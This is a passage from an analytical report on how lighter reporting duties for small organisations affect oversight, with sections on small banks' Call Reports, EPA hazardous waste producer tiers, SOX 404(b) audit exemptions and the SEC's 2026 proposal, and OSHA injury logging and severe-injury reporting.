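The bank failures of 2023 are an obvious test of whether the reduced reports left out signs of danger. Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, for each type of account ownership. Depositors with more than that have a reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, so a bank with many of them is vulnerable to a run. Only banks with at least $1 billion in assets have to estimate their uninsured deposits in the Call Report.

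This gap did not matter in the three large failures. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank each had more than $100 billion in assets, so they could not use the short form and had to report the estimate. At the end of 2022, about 94 per cent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and 90 per cent of Signature's were uninsured. These figures were public, but supervisors did not act on them in time.

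Two very small banks also failed that year, and neither had to report the estimate. Heartland Tri-State Bank in Kansas collapsed after its chief executive sent about $47 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency scam over a few weeks, too quickly for a quarterly report of any length to help. Citizens Bank in Sac City, Iowa, made too many bad loans to trucking companies, and neither the long form nor the short form has a line for trucking loans.

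Regulators can also roughly estimate a small bank's uninsured deposits from other items it reports. If a bank reports 100 accounts above the $250,000 insurance limit, holding $60 million in total, insurance covers $25 million and about $35 million is uninsured. The true figure will differ if, for example, some customers have several accounts. But a bank's own estimate can be wrong too. In July 2023 the FDIC warned that some banks had understated their uninsured deposits by leaving out those they had backed with collateral.

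No item that the short form omitted was central to any of the five failures. That is reassuring about the cuts made so far, but less so about extending the short form to larger banks. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC asked in their *Request for Information* (2025) whether banks with "significantly greater than $5 billion" in assets should be able to use it, and whether eligibility should depend on a bank's capital or its type of business. Such a test could work better than size alone, since a $10 billion bank with ordinary local customers may be safer than a $3 billion one that depends on a few rich depositors.

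The small banks' association proposed going further, with community banks reporting only a balance sheet, an income statement and a statement of changes in shareholders' equity in the first and third quarters (ICBA, 2026). If borrowers started missing payments in January, regulators might not see detailed figures on late payments until the June report, although they could see signs of the problem earlier in the bank's income statement.

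Examiners will also visit some banks less often. As many as 188 more community banks may qualify for an examination every 18 months, according to *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026). A bank on that schedule files six quarterly reports between examinations, and under ICBA's proposal three of them would contain only the basic statements.

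## Small producers of hazardous waste and the out-of-date register

Most American businesses that produce hazardous waste don't have to appear on any federal list, whereas a bank that files the shorter quarterly report still appears on its regulators' lists. Of the businesses that do have to appear, thousands registered once and had not updated their entry in more than twenty years.

### Three tiers by weight

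The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 required EPA to regulate hazardous waste from production to final disposal. States run most of the programme. EPA sorts sites into tiers by the weight of hazardous waste they produce in a calendar month, so a site can change tier from one month to the next, and a large company's branch office can be in the lowest tier.

| Tier | Waste per month | Identification number | Shipping manifest | Regular report |
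|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large producer | 1,000 kg or more | Yes | Yes | Every two years, with types, quantities and destinations |
| Small producer | 100 to 1,000 kg | Yes | Yes | None until 2021, then basic details every four years |
| Very small producer | 100 kg or less | No | No | None |

A hundred kilograms is about half a standard drum of liquid. The limits are much lower for the most poisonous wastes. A site that produces more than one kilogram of those in a month counts as large, according to EPA's *Generator Summary Chart*. A manifest is a form that travels with each shipment. The disposal site sends a signed copy back so the producer can tell whether the load arrived.

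Duties at the site also depend on the producer's size. Large and small producers must label their containers with the hazard and the date they began filling them. Large producers must also write a contingency plan and keep training records, while small ones need only make arrangements with the local emergency services and post emergency details by the phone, according to an EPA paperwork statement. A very small producer must work out which of its wastes are hazardous, stay under the limit, and send the waste somewhere allowed to accept it, which can be an ordinary town landfill.

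### The exemption of 1980

In 1978 EPA proposed to exempt sites producing less than 100 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, but the rules it issued in May 1980 set the limit at 1,000 kilograms. EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System* (1985) explains that about 97 per cent of producers fell below the higher limit and together accounted for less than 1 per cent of the waste. Regulating them all "would far outstrip the limited Agency resources", so EPA decided to concentrate on larger producers, although its own review of damage cases pointed to a limit of 100 kilograms. It said it intended to lower the limit to that level within two to five years.

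EPA later used similar arithmetic to defend wider use of the short form for chemical releases, but in 1980 it was mainly trying to save its own staff time.

In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of November 1984, Congress ordered EPA to write rules by the end of March 1986 for sites producing between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month. It also set default duties that would apply if EPA missed the date. EPA could ask less of these sites than of large ones, because many were small businesses. An EPA survey found that 85 per cent of them were outside manufacturing, and nearly 70 per cent of those maintained vehicles.

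EPA's final rule, *Hazardous Waste Management System* (1986), kept most of the technical standards for these sites but reduced the paperwork. The sites did not have to file the two-yearly report or write a formal contingency plan. EPA had also planned to let them use a single-copy manifest, but decided against it after concluding that the full version was little trouble and essential for safety. Some commenters objected that although these producers accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the waste nationally, their share could be much higher in a particular area. EPA agreed that it could, but replied that each site still had less to spill than a large one and that less paperwork would not significantly increase the risk.

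A small producer thus had to notify EPA once, to get the identification number it needed to ship its waste. Federal law did not require it to notify the agency again if it moved to another tier, changed owners or closed.

### What EPA could not count

When EPA proposed to overhaul these rules thirty years later, it could only estimate how many businesses they covered. EPA's *Hazardous Waste Generator Improvements* (2015) put the number of affected producers between 353,000 and 543,000, including 293,000 to 470,000 in the lightest tier. Elsewhere it gave the total as roughly 400,000 to 500,000. In the final rule, EPA (2016) raised its estimate for the lightest tier to between 353,000 and 592,000.

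EPA estimated the number of very small producers by extrapolation. Some states require these businesses to get an identification number. In those states, EPA calculated how many very small producers there were for every small or large one, then applied the ratios to the other states. As an invented example, if a state with good records had eight very small producers for every small one, a state with 1,000 small producers on its list would have an estimated 8,000 very small ones. But if 300 of the 1,000 had closed, the estimate would be 2,400 too high.

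All small producers had to register, so EPA should have known exactly how many there were. But it could only estimate the number at between 49,900 and 64,300, relying partly on reports from disposal sites. In a 2012 check of the database, EPA had found thousands of small producers whose last notification was more than twenty years old. It doubted that a business last heard from before 1990 was still active and in the same tier.

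EPA had much better information about large producers because they reported every two years. About 20,800 of them produced some 35 million tons of hazardous waste in 2013, and the 50 largest sites accounted for 83 per cent of the reported total. EPA therefore knew where nearly all the waste came from, but had poor information about most of the sites that produced it.

### What old entries do to inspections and enforcement

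Inspectors use the register to decide which sites to visit. If the register is out of date, they spend some time on businesses that no longer produce waste and have less for the others. EPA complained that federal and state staff had to clean up the data each time they wanted to use it, even to offer businesses help with the rules. It thought this could increase the risk of environmental damage, but did not point to a spill that a better register would have prevented.

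The register also names the site's owner, who is legally responsible for the waste. If the business has been sold since it registered, the entry names the wrong person.

Emergency services probably lose less, because a fire crew can learn what is in a drum from its label, and small producers have to make arrangements with local responders whether or not their register entry is current. However, a county official checking that all small producers had made those arrangements would need an up-to-date list of the producers.

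A closed business may also leave hazardous waste behind. EPA compiled a list of cases from Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated land, in which producers had stored hazardous waste in containers and then abandoned the site. Until the 2016 rule, even large producers did not have to tell EPA that they were closing. They must now give 30 days' notice and report afterwards whether they managed to clean up. Small producers have no such duty, so a closed workshop that left leaking drums may look the same in the database as one that left nothing.

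### Notification every four years

To solve this, EPA proposed that small producers notify it again every two years, at about the same time as large producers submit their reports. Several states and a group of federal and state data specialists said that they could not handle both at once. The final rule therefore requires small producers to notify EPA every four years, starting on 1 September 2021, in years when large producers have no report due.

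The form asks for the site's name, address and contact, its industry, its owner and operator, and the types of waste it handles. Someone has to sign it to certify that the details are correct. A business whose details haven't changed can check its last form and submit the same information.

EPA estimated that the whole rule, which made more than 60 changes, would cost industry between $5.9 million and $13.3 million a year. Even if the higher figure fell entirely on large and small producers, and there were only 70,700 of them, the lowest number consistent with EPA's estimates, the average would be less than $190 a year for the whole rule, of which the form is only one part. For a typical garage or printer, the cost is mostly the time spent filling in the form.

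EPA had considered requiring a new form only when a business changed owner or tier. That would have meant fewer forms, but an official looking at a ten-year-old entry could not have told whether nothing had changed or the business had ignored the rule. A business that had closed would not have sent a form. Minnesota already had such a rule, and its pollution agency strongly advised EPA not to copy it.

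Some companies argued that EPA already had the information, because disposal sites report whose waste they receive and manifests record each shipment. EPA replied that the disposal reports give a producer's number but not its tier. Manifests did not give the tier either, and at the time they belonged to the states. The companies' objection is stronger now that officials can search manifests electronically. Since January 2025, large and small producers have also had to keep an account in EPA's waste database, according to an EPA bulletin. But inspectors would particularly want to find a business that lets drums pile up behind its workshop for years, and shipping records do not include it because it ships nothing.

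Retailers asked EPA to limit the duty to renotify for their stores and to let large chains send one update listing only the main changes. EPA kept the duty but said it was still looking at how to treat retailers. Other commenters wanted a box to tick if nothing had changed, and EPA promised to explore the idea. In 2025 Michigan still accepted only a complete, signed form, according to Michigan EGLE's *Renotification for small quantity generators of hazardous waste* (2025).

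### The rounds of 2021 and 2025

Before the first deadline, EPA encouraged states to remove out-of-date entries from their lists. Salyer (2020), in *Implementing the Small Quantity Generator Re-Notification Requirement*, told EPA's regional offices that states could reasonably remove a business if the database showed no shipments, notifications or inspections for ten years. Officials with more time could phone the business, drive past it or look at satellite images. Some states asked whether small producers' annual fees could count as notification, since a payment may show that a business is still operating. Salyer said no, because payment records may lack a signature certifying the details, which could make the rules harder to enforce.

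States ran similar checks before the 2025 deadline. EPA's *Small Quantity Generator Data Cleanup Instructions for Metabase* describes a search that marks businesses with no recent records as "OUT". Some of these businesses may still be producing waste, so the instructions advise officials to check shipping records, look the business up online, or contact it. An official who skips those checks could remove a business that still produces waste from the register.

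Another clean-up was needed, which suggests that the 2021 round had not fixed the lists. One reason is that most states run their own programmes and have to adopt the rule before it applies there. Salyer had expected some to miss the first deadline. Even in 2025 the federal duty applied only in states that had adopted the rule, in Iowa and Alaska (where EPA runs the programme itself), and in Indian country and most US territories.

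It is unclear how much the lists have improved. EPA's web page *Re-Notification Requirement for Small Quantity Generators*, last updated two months after the 2025 deadline, gives the dates of future rounds but not how many businesses filed or how many entries states removed.

The gap between forms can also be much longer than four years. Georgia EPD's *Small Quantity Generator Requirements* follows EPA in accepting any full form filed in the four years before the deadline. A business that filed in October 2021 had therefore already met the 2025 deadline and could wait until August 2029, nearly eight years, to file again.

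### Why the lightest tier is still off the list

The 2016 rule did not add very small producers to the register. PRINTING United Alliance's *EPA Small Quantity Generator Renotification Requirement* (2025) explains that they don't need an identification number and so have nothing to renew. The 1984 law lets EPA regulate these businesses if it finds this necessary to protect health or the environment. But EPA estimates that there are seven to nine times as many of them as small producers, and states had already said that forms from the small producers every two years would be too much.

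The tier also depends on each business classifying its own waste correctly. EPA looked at inspections in Kansas and Iowa and found businesses that had made mistakes and belonged in a higher tier. Their waste may go to an ordinary landfill when it should go to a licensed hazardous waste site. Without a full list to sample from, EPA cannot easily find out how common these mistakes are. In 2015 it asked for comments on requiring very small producers to document how they had classified their waste. It thought this would cost each producer little, but the final rule did not require it.

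Registering was little work for the businesses, but the states had to process the forms, and their workload is the main reason the interval for updating the register is four years instead of two. It is harder to prove that the register is the most harmful duty to omit, because storage standards and manifests do more to prevent a leak than a database entry does. EPA had good reason to protect them when it cut paperwork in 1986. But inspectors need the register to find the businesses that should be following those standards, and it loses much of its value if nobody updates it.

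Larger companies can supply some of the missing entries. Since the 2016 rule, a very small site may send its waste to a large site under the same ownership, provided the large site gives EPA the small one's name and address. EPA chose this arrangement because one large site can notify it on behalf of many small ones. To address the disposal problem, Minnesota has approved 31 large producers to collect waste from any very small producer in the state, including those they don't own.

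## Small public companies excused from audits of their internal controls

Very small waste producers decide for themselves whether their waste counts as hazardous, and EPA can't easily find out how often they are wrong. Investors have a similar problem with small public companies. Every U.S. public company must state each year whether its financial controls work, but more than half don't need an auditor to check the statement. Accounting researchers have tried to measure the harm this does. Regulators want to extend the exemption to much larger companies.

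### What the auditor checks

Internal controls over financial reporting are the routines that keep a company's accounts accurate and its money safe. For example, a company may have one employee approve new suppliers and another pay them, so that neither alone can pay an invented supplier.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404(a), a company's managers must assess its internal controls and publish their conclusion in the annual report. They can't call the controls effective if they know of a "material weakness", a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts unnoticed. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls too and publish an opinion on them.

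A company that is exempt from section 404(b) must still have its accounts audited. The auditor has to understand how the controls are meant to work, and must tell the managers and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness found during the audit. But the auditor doesn't have to test whether the controls work in practice or report on them to investors, so the statement investors get about the controls is unaudited. In the example, the auditor could confirm that every supplier the company paid was real without noticing that one clerk had been approving and paying them all.

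### Who is exempt

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, sorts companies into tiers mainly by "public float", the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float of at least $75 million have had to comply with section 404(b) since 2004. The SEC kept postponing the requirement for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. The exemption covered about 5,500 companies, 61 per cent of the total, according to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013).

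In 2012, Congress exempted newly listed companies from the audits to encourage more businesses to go public. In 2020, the SEC extended the exemption to companies with low revenue. Many of these low-revenue companies are biotechnology firms, which can spend years developing a drug before they sell anything.

| Change | Companies it excuses from the auditor's check |
|---|---|
| 2010 law | Float under $75 million |
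| 2012 law | Newly listed, with revenue under about $1 billion (now $1.235 billion), for up to five years |
| 2020 SEC rule | Float of $75 million to $700 million, with revenue under $100 million |
| 2026 SEC proposal | Float under $2 billion, or less than five years of public reporting |

Exempt companies can still pay for an audit of their internal controls, but fewer than 6 per cent did so in 2024, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). In 2013 GAO recommended that the SEC consider making companies disclose whether they had had the audit. The SEC replied that investors could work it out from the information available. Since April 2020, the annual report form has had a box for companies to tick if they had the audit. The box doesn't make managers' statements about their controls any more reliable, but it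 costs almost nothing and shows investors which statements no outside auditor has checked.

### Two studies with different answers

Exempt companies report weak controls far more often than others. In recent years about 42 per cent of companies in the SEC's smallest tier have reported a material weakness, compared with 16 per cent in the middle tier and 5 per cent in the largest. About a quarter of the smallest companies reported weak controls four years in a row. However, small and young companies tend to have weaker controls, so the exemption may not be the cause. The figures also leave out companies that had weak controls but reported no weakness.

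Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, tried to estimate what those wrong statements cost between 2007 and 2014. No public record lists the companies that wrongly called their controls effective, so the researchers had to infer which ones had, and the estimates of harm depend on that inference. They found that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees, but companies with undisclosed weaknesses lost $719 million in operating performance because they did not fix them. Those companies' share prices also fell later than they would have if investors had known about the weaknesses, and the delayed falls came to $935 million.

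The two costs should not be added together. The $719 million is money that the companies failed to earn. The $935 million fall would have happened anyway, only sooner, so the delay mostly shifted the loss from people who sold their shares in the meantime to the people who bought them. The $719 million alone was almost twice the saving. The saving was also spread across the shareholders of every exempt company, while the losses fell on those who owned shares in the companies that had misreported.

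*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019), a working paper last revised in November 2024, studied the 2020 exemption. It compared companies below the $100 million revenue threshold with companies just above it, before and after the change. For example, using invented figures, if the share of companies reporting weaknesses rose from 20 to 25 per cent below the threshold and from 15 to 20 per cent above it, the exemption would not explain the increase, because both groups rose by five points.

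They made this comparison for material weaknesses, accounting errors, and unusual gaps between reported profit and cash received, which can be a sign of manipulation. They found no evidence that any of the three got worse at the exempt companies.

### Why the studies disagree

The later study has the stronger design, because it compares similar companies and doesn't depend on guesses about which ones are hiding something. But most of the companies it covers, which lost the auditor's check in 2020, had been through that check recently, so they had already built their controls and had auditors test them. The SEC expects controls to weaken only gradually after such a change, if they do at all. The companies exempted in 2010 had never been required to have their controls audited. The later study's null result therefore applies better to a company that drops the audit after several years than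 to one that has never had it.

The later study also relies partly on managers' own statements to count weaknesses. If managers let more weaknesses develop but also missed more of them, the number they reported could stay the same. Counting errors in the accounts helps, but a company can take years to find and correct one.

Audits have also changed since the early studies. Auditors now have to consider controls as part of an ordinary audit, and they have years of experience auditing controls and financial statements together. The SEC thinks this may have reduced both the cost and the benefit of the separate check on controls. The harm that Ge and colleagues estimated might therefore be smaller if the same companies were exempt today.

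GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 100 companies that had to correct and reissue their accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73 per cent) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59 per cent). GAO warned that its sample could not represent all companies, and a gap of this size between such small groups could well be due to chance. The sample includes only companies whose errors came to light.

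Larger counts are inconclusive. Between 2014 and 2016, 2.5 per cent of small exempt companies had to make a major correction to their accounts each year, about the same as the 2.7 per cent of companies in the next tier up, whose auditors did check their controls. The rate was 4 per cent among newly listed exempt companies, which are generally younger.

Auditors also miss many bad controls. GAO described a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. It found that auditors had warned of bad controls in only 34 per cent of cases, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. In the other 66 per cent, the auditor approved the controls and changed the opinion only after the problem became public. Investors in an exempt company would therefore often have received no warning even if its controls had been audited.

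The evidence suggests that the exemption did little harm in its first few years at companies whose internal controls had already been audited. It probably did more harm at some companies that had not had such an audit, but how much is uncertain.

### What the check costs

Companies don't report the cost of the internal control audit separately, because the auditor examines the controls and the accounts together. GAO therefore looked at total audit fees for 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year of the change. They had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared for the change, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after.

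Audit fees are only part of the cost. One exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Other small companies have told the SEC that they would rather spend the money on scientists and clinical trials.

The burden shrinks as companies grow. A cost of $219,000 is about 0.3 per cent of a $75 million float, but about 0.01 per cent of a $1.9 billion float. The larger company would pay more for its audit, but even five times as much would be only 0.06 per cent of its float.

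McCallen and colleagues infer from the rarity of voluntary checks that most companies don't think the checks are worth the money. That is probably true for the companies themselves, but, as the SEC acknowledges, managers may ignore benefits to people outside the company, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole. A manager who suspects that the controls are bad also has a reason not to have an auditor test them.

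### The proposal of May 2026

In May 2026 the SEC proposed replacing its overlapping tiers of public companies with two main ones. The upper tier would include only companies that had filed public reports for at least five years and had a float of $2 billion or more for two years running. Companies in the lower tier would be exempt from audits of their internal controls. They would make up 80.8 per cent of public companies and 6.5 per cent of the total float, according to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026).

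About 52 per cent of companies are already in the lightest current tier. The proposal would excuse another 1,596 companies from audits of their internal controls, or nearly 60 per cent of those that now need them. Of the 1,596, 964 are in the SEC's current top tier.

Lower-tier companies could also leave the sections on risk factors and market risk out of their reports, give two years of audited accounts instead of three, and publish less about executives' pay. Their shareholders would lose an advisory vote on that pay. However, these companies would have to start describing any important questions from SEC staff that they had not resolved, as every company would.

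The SEC argues for the new threshold on the grounds that rising share prices have pushed more companies over the old one. In 2005, the top tier began at a float of $700 million and included 18 per cent of companies, which made up about 95 per cent of the market's value. By 2024, 35 per cent of companies were above that threshold. Raising it to $2 billion would roughly restore the original proportions.

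This is a good reason to move the $700 million threshold, but the SEC set that threshold to decide which companies had to file their reports soonest. The threshold for requiring an audit of internal controls was $75 million, and the proposal would raise it about 27-fold for companies with revenue over $100 million that have been listed for more than five years.

The SEC also hopes lower costs will encourage companies to go public and stay public. The number of companies filing reports on its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. Investors learn far less about a company that stays private. But the SEC cites research on both sides, including studies that attribute the decline to mergers and the growth of private investment.

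On the risk to investors, the SEC notes that managers would still have to assess their controls and auditors would still audit the accounts. The newly exempt companies would also be larger and more established than those already exempt, and more analysts follow them, so auditors would probably have found fewer weaknesses in their controls. But the SEC concedes that these controls may be better partly because auditors have been checking them. The research on earlier exemptions mostly covers smaller companies, so it can't settle this.

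The SEC estimates that the whole proposal would save companies about $1.87 billion a year. It estimates annual costs of $73,960, which covers only extra compliance work. The SEC discusses the information that investors would lose but doesn't put a price on it. EPA also left the cost of lost information out of its economic analysis of the chemical reporting rule. The estimates by Ge and colleagues suggest that this cost can exceed the savings, at least among very small companies.

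### Objections and current status

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler tiers but urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. One objection is that the five-year rule would put some very large businesses in the lower tier because they recently separated from a parent company. GE Vernova, an energy company that used to be part of General Electric, has a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It must have its controls audited now, but would no longer have to under the proposal. Georgiev suggests that companies now in the top tier should keep their status, and that large spin-offs should have a much shorter wait before the audit requirement applies. These changes would keep the requirement for companies like GE Vernova without affecting small companies.

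Share of the market is also a poor measure of the effect. Like EPA's count of chemical releases in pounds, it is a total, and it is of little use to a person with savings in one exempt company. The lower tier's 6.5 per cent is also a large sum. It would be nearly $3 trillion, since the total float was about $45 trillion in 2024 by the SEC's figures.

Georgiev also doubts that the SEC has the legal power to go this far. The 2010 law exempts companies below certain tiers but lets the SEC define those tiers, so the SEC can widen the exemption by changing a definition. Georgiev argues that Congress may not have meant to let the SEC exempt most public companies that way, and that Congress intended the lighter rules for newly listed companies to be temporary.

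Public comments closed on 20 July 2026. The SEC was still finalising its 2026 rules in mid-October (Ouseph, *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?*, 2026). If it adopts them before the end of the year, they could apply as early as 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* (Maynard Nexsen, 2026).

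### How the threshold kept rising

In 2011 the SEC's staff studied companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million and recommended no change to which companies needed an audit of their internal controls. In 2018 the SEC let companies with floats of up to $250 million file shorter reports, but still required the audit for those above $75 million. In 2020 it exempted those with low revenue. It kept the requirement for the rest because it was concerned that their accounts would become less reliable. In 2026 it proposed to exempt nearly all of them, along with companies up to eight times as large.

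Some increase in the threshold is reasonable, since a fixed dollar amount covers more companies as prices rise. But the SEC also cites earlier exemptions to justify the new one. It says the five-year exemption for newly listed companies has "generally" not raised concerns about protecting investors, and it proposes a similar period for every new company, whatever its size. An exemption can appear harmless partly because nobody is checking, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence for extending it.

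Companies may also try to stay below the threshold. The SEC cites a study that found companies clustered just below three of its float thresholds between 1992 and 2018, mainly by borrowing money instead of selling shares. If this happened at $2 billion, more companies would be excused from the audit than the SEC has estimated.

The definition of "small" is also widening. The May proposal would raise the asset limit for a company to count as a small entity under the Regulatory Flexibility Act from $5 million to $35 million. In November 2026 the SEC adopted a separate rule that counts more mutual funds and investment advisers as small entities, according to Law360's *SEC Classifies More Funds, Advisers As 'Small Entities'*. Both changes increase the number of organisations for which the SEC has to consider lighter rules in future, though neither shortens a report by itself.

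## Workplace injuries: no logs for the smallest employers, severe cases reported by all

The lighter rules for chemical releases, mortgages, bank accounts, hazardous waste and audits mostly cut scheduled duties. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has likewise excused the smallest employers from routinely logging injuries, but it still requires almost every employer, however small, to report when a worker dies or suffers a severe injury. This rule requires nothing of a firm until somebody gets hurt, and OSHA has learned from these reports of many hazards it would otherwise have missed. However, the reports depend on employers knowing and obeying the rule, which small employers do least often.

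### The two duties

Employers that have to keep a log must record each work-related injury or illness that leads to death, unconsciousness, time off, lighter duties or treatment beyond first aid. They must also describe each case on a separate form, post the year's totals at the workplace and keep the records for five years. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, excuses companies that had ten or fewer employees at all times in the previous year. OSHA also excuses workplaces in many low-hazard industries.

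Most workplaces therefore have no log. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (2019), a paperwork statement for the national injury survey, reported about 8.1 million workplaces in the survey's scope. Only about 800,000 employers routinely kept records. The rest were exempt or had no injuries to record.

The duty to report severe cases has no exemption for size or industry. Employers must report a death within 8 hours and, since 1 January 2015, a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. Before then, they had to report nonfatal injuries only if one accident put at least three workers in hospital, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021). The main gap is in farming, because a recurring clause in OSHA's budget exempts farms with ten or fewer employees from the whole safety law.

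| Record | Who has to produce it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Injury log | Employers with more than ten staff, outside low-hazard industries | Mostly stays at the workplace, where inspectors can ask for it |
| Yearly totals | Log-keeping sites with 250 or more staff, and sites with 20 to 249 in certain industries | OSHA |
| Severe injury report | Almost all employers | OSHA, which publishes it without the worker's name |
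| National survey | A sample of workplaces of all sizes | Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes only statistics |

### What OSHA learned from the reports

In 2015 employers reported 10,388 severe injuries, including 7,636 hospital admissions and 2,644 amputations. Inspectors visited about a third of the workplaces, and 58 per cent of those that had reported an amputation. Michaels, then the head of OSHA, wrote in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016) that in most of these cases OSHA "would never have learned about the hazards" without the employer's report.

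From the reports, OSHA's Atlanta office also noticed that many workers in supermarket delis and restaurants were losing fingertips to food slicers, and it sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations. At one food processing plant in Georgia, a worker lost a finger, another lost a hand and a third went to hospital with burns, all within six weeks. OSHA would not have heard about any of these three injuries under the old rule.

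Michaels evaluated OSHA's own programme, mainly from individual cases, and did not measure whether injuries fell as a result. The evaluation is good evidence that OSHA found new hazards but weak evidence that workplaces became safer.

Outsiders also use the reports, because OSHA publishes each one with the workplace's name and address. Health researchers used them for *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* and found them useful "despite significant underreporting".

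Employers reported 9,034 severe injuries in 2024, the latest full year, according to OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses*. They reported 7,327 hospital admissions, down from an average of 8,004 a year from 2015 to 2023, and 2,426 amputations, down from an average of 2,598. These figures cover only about half of American workers, because many states run their own safety programmes. OSHA also warns that employers leave cases out. The reports alone can't show whether the numbers fell because work became safer or because employers reported less.

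### Why small employers miss the duty

Partly by comparing employers' reports with workers' compensation claims, Michaels estimated that employers had failed to report perhaps half or more of severe injuries in the first year. Massachusetts health officials later picked out 120 of the most serious amputations from such claims and found that employers had reported only 38 to OSHA.

The most detailed evidence comes from Michigan, which runs its own safety programme under the same reporting rule and also requires hospitals to report work injuries. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, matched the two sets of records by worker's name, company, date and injury. Of the 2,887 workers they found who had gone into hospital between 2016 and 2018, employers had reported 44 per cent, a share that barely rose over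 the three years. The share was 33 per cent at companies with ten or fewer staff, 48 per cent at those with 11 to 249, and 68 per cent at larger ones. In farming it was 8 per cent.

These figures probably overstate how often employers reported injuries. Employers had reported only 611, or 27 per cent, of the 2,238 workers on the hospitals' list. The hospitals had missed 649 workers whom employers reported, so some workers were presumably on neither list. The rates by company size also leave out 548 workers whose employer's size the researchers could not determine, and most of those cases had gone unreported.

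Michaels thought that many small and medium-sized employers did not know about the rule. This is plausible because they rarely need it. OSHA's 9,034 reports for 2024 came from employers of very roughly 75 million people. Even if the true number of severe injuries was twice as high, an average firm with eight employees would have one about every 500 years. The owner has little reason to learn the rule before an accident, and then has 24 hours to find out about it while dealing with the injury. A large company, or a device manufacturer that often has malfunctions to report, has staff who already know the procedure.

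Other employers know the rule and ignore it. In 2016 OSHA raised the basic fine for not reporting a severe injury from $1,000 to $5,000 and let its local directors charge up to $7,000. But *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2018) found that OSHA often did not fine employers who reported late. Auditors reviewed 21 cases reported 2 to 47 days after the accident and concluded that OSHA should have issued a fine in 17. The law also gives OSHA only six months to cite a violation. One manager told GAO that if an inspector discovers a four-month-old unreported injury and the case takes three months to prepare, OSHA can no longer penalise the employer.

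### Hospital records as a check

Michigan's hospital records made up for some of this. State inspectors used them to find workplaces whose employers had not reported an injury, and visited 130 of them. At 66, the hazard that had put somebody in hospital was still there, and inspectors might have missed it without the records. In one case a roofer had fallen 22 feet onto a concrete driveway, and six months later the company's workers still had no protection against falls.

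The check is slow because hospitals send their records every three months. Inspectors usually responded to an employer's report within a month but could take up to six months to follow up on one from a hospital.

OSHA has no national equivalent. Its officials told the inspector general's auditors that workers' compensation data were not readily available in every state. OSHA also said it was unclear what more guidance or training could do to prevent underreporting unless Congress changed the law to let agencies share information or gave OSHA substantially more money to look for missing cases.

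### What happens after a report

OSHA does not have enough inspectors to visit every workplace that reports an injury. In 2015 it handled 62 per cent of the reports by asking the employer to investigate and propose a remedy, which takes far fewer OSHA resources than an inspection.

The inspector general's auditors examined 63 of these investigations. Every employer had described how it would remove the hazard, but OSHA had closed 37 of the cases without evidence that the employer had done so. In one, a worker had broken both ankles when a heavy scale slid off a platform. The employer promised to fit supports and train its staff, and OSHA closed the case a day after receiving the plan. OSHA's guidance told local offices to inspect a random selection of closed cases to check that employers had been accurate, but the offices had not inspected any. OSHA had also left employers to investigate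 906 cases that its rules required it to inspect, most of them under a programme to prevent amputations.

OSHA had received a prompt report of the injury but accepted a statement about the repair without checking it. It replied that the law requires an employer only to report the injury, not to investigate it or prove that the hazard is gone. It agreed to start monitoring the investigations.

The Michigan inspections suggest that monitoring matters, because many employers reported an injury but left its cause in place until an inspector came. Inspectors found the original hazard uncorrected at 54 per cent of the workplaces that had reported the injury and 51 per cent of those that had not. The comparison is a little unfair to the employers that reported, because inspectors usually reached them sooner.

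### What the missing logs would show

Severe injuries often follow earlier signs of trouble. Michaels wrote that OSHA would too often investigate a death and find a history of serious injuries at the same workplace. Suppose two workers at a joinery with eight staff need stitches after cuts from the same saw, and a year later a third loses a finger to it. OSHA hears only about the amputation. At a joinery with twenty staff, the first two cuts should be in the log, where the manager might notice the pattern and an inspector could find it after the amputation.

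However, OSHA would probably not have seen either log before the amputation, since most logs stay at the workplace. OSHA collects yearly totals from larger sites and uses them to choose places with high injury rates for full inspections. A workplace with fewer than twenty staff would not be in those totals even if it kept a perfect log. Many larger sites are missing too. GAO estimated that employers had sent in 2018 totals for only 46 per cent of the sites that met the reporting criteria. In 2019 OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have filed, and mailed reminders to about 27,000 of them.

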